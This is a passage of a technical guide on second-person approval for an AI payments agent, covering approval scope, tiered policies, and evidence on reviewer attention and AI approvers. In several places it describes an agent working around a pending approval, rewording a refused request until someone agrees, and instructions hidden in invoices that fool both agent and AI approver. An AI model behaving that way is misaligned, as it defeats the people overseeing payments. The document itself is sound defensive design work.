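        return report("not approved")

    approval = reply["result"]["approval"]
    query = build_query(saved.call, current_facts(saved.call))
    query["context"]["approval"] = approval
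    answer = pdp.evaluate(query)
    if answer["decision"] is not True:
        return report(answer.get("context", {}).get("reason"))

    if not approvals.mark_used(approval["id"]):
        return report("approval already used")
    return pay(saved.call, idempotency_key=saved.payment_key)
```

The `mark_used` function must run as one indivisible step, as in Schrock's protocol, because the PDP may return "true" to two copies of the PEP at once.

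A crash after that step leaves it unclear whether the money moved. The PEP should then query the payment service for the outcome of `payment_key` before anybody requests another approval. In Pan and Hou's system, every tool that changes data accepts such a key. If the tool receives the same key again within a set period, 24 hours by default, it returns the first result without repeating the action.

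### Changes that the policy doesn't test

A new decision catches only changes that affect the policy's result. Bob may have based his approval on other facts, such as a delivery note that somebody later withdrew. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) address this by recording what each approval was based on.

In their example, an insurance agent may pay claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The researchers distinguish the approval from an "allowance", which is the system's current permission to act on it. The system stores the facts, policy versions and authority behind the decision, and withdraws the allowance if any of them changes. The allowance stays withdrawn even if the old value returns, because the history still contains the change.

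They tested the design on 42 scripted cases, 27 of which contained a specified failure. Later events invalidated 15 approvals, and the system identified all of them. It held 14 of the affected actions before they ran. In the remaining case, the change came after a valid action had begun, so the system had to compensate for its effect. The comparison configuration identified none of the 15 invalidated approvals.

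The result shows little more than that the design does what its specification requires. The researchers wrote the rules and the cases, and they tested no language model or live business system. They built the comparison configuration so that it never rechecks an approval, so it was bound to score zero. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a policy engine could detect many of the same changes by checking again just before the action. AARP's second query does this, so the test doesn't show that their design is better than AARP. Two of the four researchers have email addresses at runctrl.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in this kind of product.

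In their figures, however, the system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a human, compared with 5 in the other configuration. It also held one action unnecessarily because an amount had changed, even though it was still within the same limit. If Bob often has to approve a payment twice, he may start to read the second request less carefully.

The company therefore has to choose which changes should cancel an approval. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, Bhadane and colleagues compared their selective method with one that treated every change as important. The second method made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the selective method did neither. But the researchers had specified in advance which facts mattered. If a company leaves out an important fact, an outdated approval will remain valid.

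The `bank_details_version` field in Alice's request applies this idea within AARP. It increases whenever someone edits the supplier's bank details, so it reveals a change even if Carol later restores the old account. A version number for the whole supplier record would be worse, because correcting a phone number would cancel Bob's approval. The PDP has to declare this field relevant to authorization too.

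A short gap remains between the PDP's answer and the payment. Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant event occur between the last check and the start of the action. A company can nearly meet this requirement if the PEP queries the PDP immediately before paying and never stores a "true" for later use. The payment service could also check the version of the bank details as it creates the transfer. Neither measure helps once the transfer has left the bank.

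### How much one approval covers

AARP allows much broader approvals than the one for Alice's payment. In one of McGuinness's examples, an agent is preparing a sales report for Alice and tries to search the company's customer database. The PDP denies the search but offers a way to request access to the whole class of customer-database tools. The agent's owner approves the request two and a half hours later. For the next seven days, the agent can use any tool in that class without another request. Another example in the draft is an approval that lets an agent call a particular tool for 30 days.

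An agent may find that it needs dozens of small permissions during one task, and reviewers who had to approve each one would soon be overwhelmed. McGuinness writes that a single broad approval can reduce the number of requests by orders of magnitude. Broad approval is sensible for searching customer records, because the owner is deciding whether the agent should be able to search them at all. The owner should still check which tools the approval covers, since one of them might delete records.

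The same setting would defeat maker-checker. If Bob's approval covered all payment tools for seven days, Alice could ask for a second payment on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday, and Bob would see neither. Re-evaluation wouldn't prevent this, because each time the PDP made a new decision, it would find a valid approval that covers the call and return "true". The log would list Bob's approval beside each payment.

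AARP's default scope is narrow, so the company mainly has to ensure that nobody widens it. It also has to add a limit of one use, because AARP requires approvals to expire but doesn't say that they work only once. These settings suit Alice's payment:

| Setting | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The same requester, tool, arguments, initiators and version of the bank details | Bob's approval covers a payment he never saw |
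| Number of uses | One | The agent pays the same invoice twice |
| Time for Bob to answer | Until 18:00 that day | Somebody approves an old request from a forgotten notification |
| Time to use the approval | Ten minutes | The PEP makes the payment long after Bob reviewed it |
| Duration that the requester asks for | The approval service ignores it | The agent obtains a longer approval than the company intended |

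Ten minutes is usually enough because the PEP checks the task at least once a minute or receives a callback. If an outage lasts longer, Bob has to approve again. Small differences between machines' clocks don't matter much here. McGuinness considers a tolerance of 30 seconds typical and recommends against more than 60.

The last row covers AARP's `requested_until` field, where the PEP can propose an end date. The approval service doesn't have to follow the proposal. In the database example, the agent asked for access until 15:00 on 19 May, and the approval lasted until 17:30. For payments, the service should always apply its own limit.

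The PDP should enforce the scope even if somebody misconfigures the approval service. The Rego policy above does this by comparing every field with the record. An approval for a whole class of tools would have no single payment to compare, so the policy would reject it.

### What the agent does while it waits and after a refusal

Waiting for Bob shouldn't stop the agent from doing unrelated work. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives a `pending_approval_id` and can continue with other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan alternative actions. Planning alternatives is risky here because the model may look for a way around the approval, so the software could return this message:

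```json
{
  "status": "waiting_for_approval",
  "message": "The payment has not been made. A finance manager has until 18:00 to decide. Do not submit it again or try to pay this invoice in another way."
}
```

The message makes a second attempt less likely, but the PEP has to prevent one. It can do this by allowing only one open request per invoice and returning the existing task if the agent tries again. It should also hold any step that depends on the payment, such as marking the invoice as paid or sending the supplier a confirmation.

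If Alice no longer wants the payment, the PEP can cancel the request, provided the approval service supports cancellation. An approval that arrives after the cancellation has no effect, because a finished task can't change its status. If she corrects the amount, the PEP should cancel the old request and submit a new one so Bob doesn't have two versions of the same payment in his queue.

When Bob refuses, the agent should tell Alice and stop working on the payment. Pan and Hou's system returns the approver's reason, which the agent can pass on to her. The agent shouldn't use that reason to rewrite and resubmit the request on its own, because it could keep adjusting the wording until somebody agreed. Alice has to decide whether to correct the payment.

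If the PDP refuses after Bob has approved, Bob should hear about it too, since he will otherwise assume that the company paid the supplier. If the PEP can't get the status of the request, McGuinness recommends that it keep blocking the call. The agent can then tell Alice that the payment hasn't gone out and that the approval service isn't responding.

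## Deciding which calls need a second person

Bob can review one €48,000 payment carefully, but he can't do the same for everything the agent does, so the company has to choose which calls reach him. Some costly mistakes will get no independent review if it sends him too few, but he may stop reading the calls if it sends too many.

### Criteria

A payment's amount limits how much money can be lost if the payment is wrong. An amount threshold is easy to check, but an agent or a clerk can evade it by splitting an invoice, so the policy should apply the threshold to the total going to one supplier over a period. Some dangerous calls have no amount, such as changing a supplier's bank details, which moves no money but redirects every later payment.

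A tool call needs less scrutiny if somebody can undo a mistake later. A user can delete a draft payment, but once the bank has sent a transfer, getting the money back depends on the recipient. Citibank found this when some of Revlon's lenders kept money it had sent them by mistake.

The company should also ask whether the action sends money or data outside the organization. The company keeps control of money it transfers between two of its own accounts, but loses control of money it pays to a supplier and of payroll records it emails to an outsider. Nobody can take back that email.

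Finally, a law, a contract or an agreement with the bank may require two people to approve a call whatever the amount, in which case the company has no trade-off to make.

A call needs a second person's approval when the initiator's mistake or dishonesty could seriously harm somebody else. The first three criteria measure how much harm a call could do, which is a reason to involve a human but doesn't determine which one. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of Alice's own notes, Alice is the right person to ask, even though the deletion is irreversible. A change to a supplier's bank details can be reversed until the next payment, but it should go to Bob because Alice could be deceived about the new account or could own it.

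### A tiered policy for the payments agent

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. Medium-risk actions proceed, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit human approval. AWS recommends writing these tiers in its policy language, Cedar, and enforcing them at the gateway in front of the tools, so they apply before a call runs. *Agentic Accountability* proposes four tiers based on stakes and reversibility, ranging from full automation to prohibition.

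The top tier in AWS's scheme requires a human but doesn't require someone other than the initiator. A company that wants maker-checker has to split that tier in two. For the payments agent, the result could be:

| Tier | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action is small or stays inside the company | Looking up an invoice, or paying €300 to a regular supplier |
| User confirms | The agent could have misunderstood, but the initiator can judge the result | Paying €4,000 to a regular supplier |
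| Second person approves | The initiator's own error or dishonesty could be costly, or a legal duty applies | Paying €48,000, paying a new account, or changing bank details |
| Deny | No approval should make the action acceptable | Paying a blocked account, or deleting payment records |

This Rego policy chooses the tier for a payment:

```rego
package payment_tier

default tier := "second_person"

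account := data.payee_accounts[input.payee_account]

tier := "deny" if {
    account.status == "blocked"
} else := "allow" if {
    routine
    input.thirty_day_total <= 500
} else := "user_confirms" if {
    routine
    input.thirty_day_total <= 10000
}

routine if {
    account.status == "active"
    account.days_in_use >= 30
    input.two_signatures_required == false
    is_number(input.thirty_day_total)
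}
```

The PEP calculates `thirty_day_total` from the company's records by adding this payment, everything the company paid the supplier in the last 30 days, and any payments still waiting. If the total left out waiting payments, the parts of a split invoice could arrive together and each would appear to be the first.

When the policy lacks a fact it needs, it sends the payment to Bob for approval by default. An account that isn't in the records can't count as routine, so the first payment to it always needs a second person's approval. The drawback is that a regular supplier with many small invoices will eventually exceed the limit on the total, so the company may want a higher limit for such suppliers.

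AWS's middle tier, which only notifies someone, is less useful for payments because the money has usually gone by the time anyone reads the notification. It suits actions that Bob could still undo, such as scheduling a payment for next week.

AWS also describes a system that scores how far an agent can be trusted and gives it more autonomy when the score stays high. A high score is a reasonable basis for moving a call from "user confirms" to "allow", because a good record is evidence that the agent rarely misreads invoices. But it shouldn't move a payment out of Bob's tier, because an agent that has carried out 10,000 instructions perfectly will also carry out a dishonest one.

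### What the reviews cost and what they catch

AWS warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and advises pausing only where human judgment changes the outcome. A rough calculation with purely illustrative figures shows how much difference this selectivity makes.

Suppose the agent makes 600 payments a day and Bob needs three minutes to review each one he is sent. If the policy sends him 4% of them, he gets 24 requests, which take 72 minutes. If it sends him 15%, he gets 90 requests, which take 4.5 hours. If he still has only 72 minutes, he has 48 seconds for each of the 90.

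Now suppose that 2% of the payments he receives are wrong. If he catches 70% of those, 0.6% of the payments he reviews are still wrong afterwards. If he catches 20%, the figure is 1.6%. Over 100 working days this gives:

| | 4% go to Bob | 15% go to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 2,400 | 9,000 |
| Wrong payments among them | 48 | 180 |
| Bob stops, if he catches 70% | 34 | 126 |
| Bob stops, if he catches 20% | 10 | 36 |
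| Hours of review | 120 | 450 |

If Bob reads just as carefully under both policies, the broader one stops nearly four times as many wrong payments. But if the extra volume lowers his catch rate from 70% to 20%, he stops 36 wrong payments instead of 34 and works 330 more hours. He also stops only 10 of the 48 errors in the largest 4% of payments, which matter most, instead of 34.

The time spent on each error caught also depends on the approver's attention. At 70% attention, it is about 3.6 hours, which is well worth spending if the error would have cost €48,000. At 20%, it is 12.5 hours.

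The calculation assumes that Bob's reviews don't affect how many wrong payments he receives. They could reduce that number, because Alice is less likely to submit a forged invoice if she expects someone to read it. They could also increase it if she checks less carefully because Bob will check too. If her error rate rose from 2% to 3% and Bob caught 20% of the errors, 2.4% of payments would be wrong, more than the 2% with no second person.

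### Evidence on collusion

Economists have tested the four-eyes principle with bribery games, in which students play for small rewards. Schikora ran one in Munich with 192 participants (*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011). A briber could send money to an official, and the experiment tripled it. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing in return, or pay a small amount to do the briber a favor. The favor cost the public, represented by either other participants or a charity, more than the two players gained. The same people played together for ten rounds.

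In two of the four versions, a pair of officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and then they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice applied, so either official could block the deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If each official had independently gone along with a quarter of the deals, only about 6% would have succeeded. Schikora concluded from the messages that the desire for profit dominated the discussions and crowded out concern for others.

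Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption when groups decided, in both China and Germany, except among German women, who were less corrupt in groups. The replication data cover 504 students (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*).

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) found more favorable results in *Do two bribe less than one?*, which required two people on the briber's side to agree. The requirement made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

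One plausible explanation is that the participants in this last experiment couldn't talk to each other. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this with 177 participants. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes whether or not they could chat, but both officials in a pair accepted 41% of bribes when they could chat and 25% when they couldn't. Talking apparently helped pairs coordinate, and it also made them more likely to refuse together. The evidence is weak because this is a student's seminar paper and the participants received snacks instead of money.

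These games make collusion unusually easy. Both officials profit from the bribe automatically, whereas Bob gains nothing from a forged invoice unless Alice offers him a share, and he risks his job if he accepts. The participants also decided jointly, instead of one making the decision and the other checking it. Still, the experiments show that a veto is weak protection when the people who hold it share an interest and can talk to each other. Alice and Bob can always talk, so having the approval service choose one of several eligible approvers after Alice submits the payment protects the company better than asking the two not to discuss it.

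### Evidence on attention

Bob's work is mostly finding honest mistakes, which hospitals have studied for longer. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies, one found an association with fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

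Simulations give somewhat better results. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

A larger trial by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors in sets of medicines, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect an error. Each nurse did both single checking and independent double-checking, in random order. In the independent double-check, two nurses separately verified the patient, drug, dose and other details.

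| | Single check | Independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% of errors detected | 77.7% |
| Five or more years of experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years of experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The small decline among the less experienced nurses could be due to chance. But these nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. Westbrook and colleagues attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

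If the same happens with payments, Alice may check an invoice less carefully because Bob will check it after her. The result also suggests choosing approvers who know the suppliers and accounts well, since only the experienced nurses benefited.

In ordinary hospital work, the check is rarely independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Westbrook's team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but truly independent checks made up 1%. In 93% of checks, the nurses shared information as they worked, which can lead the second nurse to see what the first one expects. The team found no association between double-checking and fewer errors. Westbrook also cites a US intensive care unit that removed mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase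 in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. She argues that nurses should decide when a second check is worthwhile.

Hospital records may not show this problem. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cautions that a documented check was not necessarily independent, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. An approval log can also fail to show the problem, even if Bob signs every entry.

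These studies are about attention, not fraud. Both nurses want the patient to get the right dose, so Westbrook's case for leaving the second check to the first person's judgment doesn't apply to payments, where Alice could decide that her own invoice didn't need one. The finding about shared information applies better. Bob will tend to confirm the agent's explanation if he reads it first, so he should start by comparing the account with the supplier's record and the amount with the purchase order.

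### How people answer an agent's prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read it. Like plans, the requests Bob receives should be few, and each should be about a result he can judge.

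An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

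The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support a product that removes most prompts. More importantly, each tester was approving their own agent's actions in the middle of a task. Bob has no task to get back to in Alice's session, and he loses little by refusing her payment, so he may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying for him, because he too would see one request after another, nearly all of them correct.

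None of the bribery games, hospital studies or prompt experiments had a second person approve an agent's tool call. Based on their results, a catch rate of 20% is as plausible as one of 70%, so a company shouldn't assume its own approvers will reach the higher figure.

### Automated screening and AI approvers

A program can check every payment without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested the check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

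Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

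For payments, the safest use of automation is to refuse calls before Bob sees them, such as those with a duplicate invoice or an amount that doesn't match the purchase order. AWS recommends this kind of first pass so that reviewers receive only the ambiguous cases. Automatic refusals save Bob's time and can't let a bad payment through, but Alice needs a way to correct wrongful ones.

Letting a program approve payments in Bob's place saves more. If it settled 66 of the 90 daily requests in the earlier example, Bob would be back to 24. This makes sense where he was only comparing two numbers, and the company should then openly move those payments to a lower tier. It doesn't work where a legal duty requires a person, where an initiator can influence the program, or where someone has to go to the warehouse to ask whether the goods arrived.

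A language model can judge less clear-cut cases, such as whether an invoice's description fits the supplier's business. But if it is built on the same model as the payments agent, the two may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. A confusing invoice may mislead both, and an instruction hidden in the invoice that works on one is likely to work on the other.

A weakness shared by the agent and the AI approver can let many more errors through. Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong and the approver catches 80% of errors. If the approver's failures are unrelated to the agent's, 0.4% of payments are still wrong after review. If half of the agent's errors come from a shared weakness, the approver misses all of those and 20% of the rest, which leaves 1.2% wrong. A test on randomly planted errors wouldn't reveal the difference, because they wouldn't be the errors the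 agent tends to make.

Using a different company's model should help, as should giving the approver the purchase order and the supplier's record instead of the agent's summary. Neither guarantees independence, since even people and software can fail on the same cases. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them, when at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to recognize.

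A human review after an automated one may therefore add less than the reviewer's usual catch rate suggests. In this experiment, it would have raised the total catch rate from 89% to just under 90%. Bob adds more if he checks what the software can't, for example by calling the supplier on a known number to confirm a new bank account.

### Measuring the catch rate

The company can test how well its own approvers catch errors by planting some, much as Anthropic's vendor did. It could run Schrock's drills by having the approval service occasionally show Bob a payment with a changed account or amount, record his answer, and never send the payment to the bank.

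A few drills aren't enough to estimate an approver's catch rate. If Bob catches 7 out of 10, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. With 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 56% to 81%. The company can get enough drills sooner by pooling results from several approvers. It should also compare busy days with quiet ones to see whether the volume is lowering their attention. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would show the pressure building before the drills do.

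If the catch rate is low on busy days, the company should first stop sending Bob requests that a purchase order can settle, and then consider raising the €10,000 limit or adding an approver. It should still send him new accounts and changes to bank details, however small the sums, because Alice's own confirmation is least useful for those calls.
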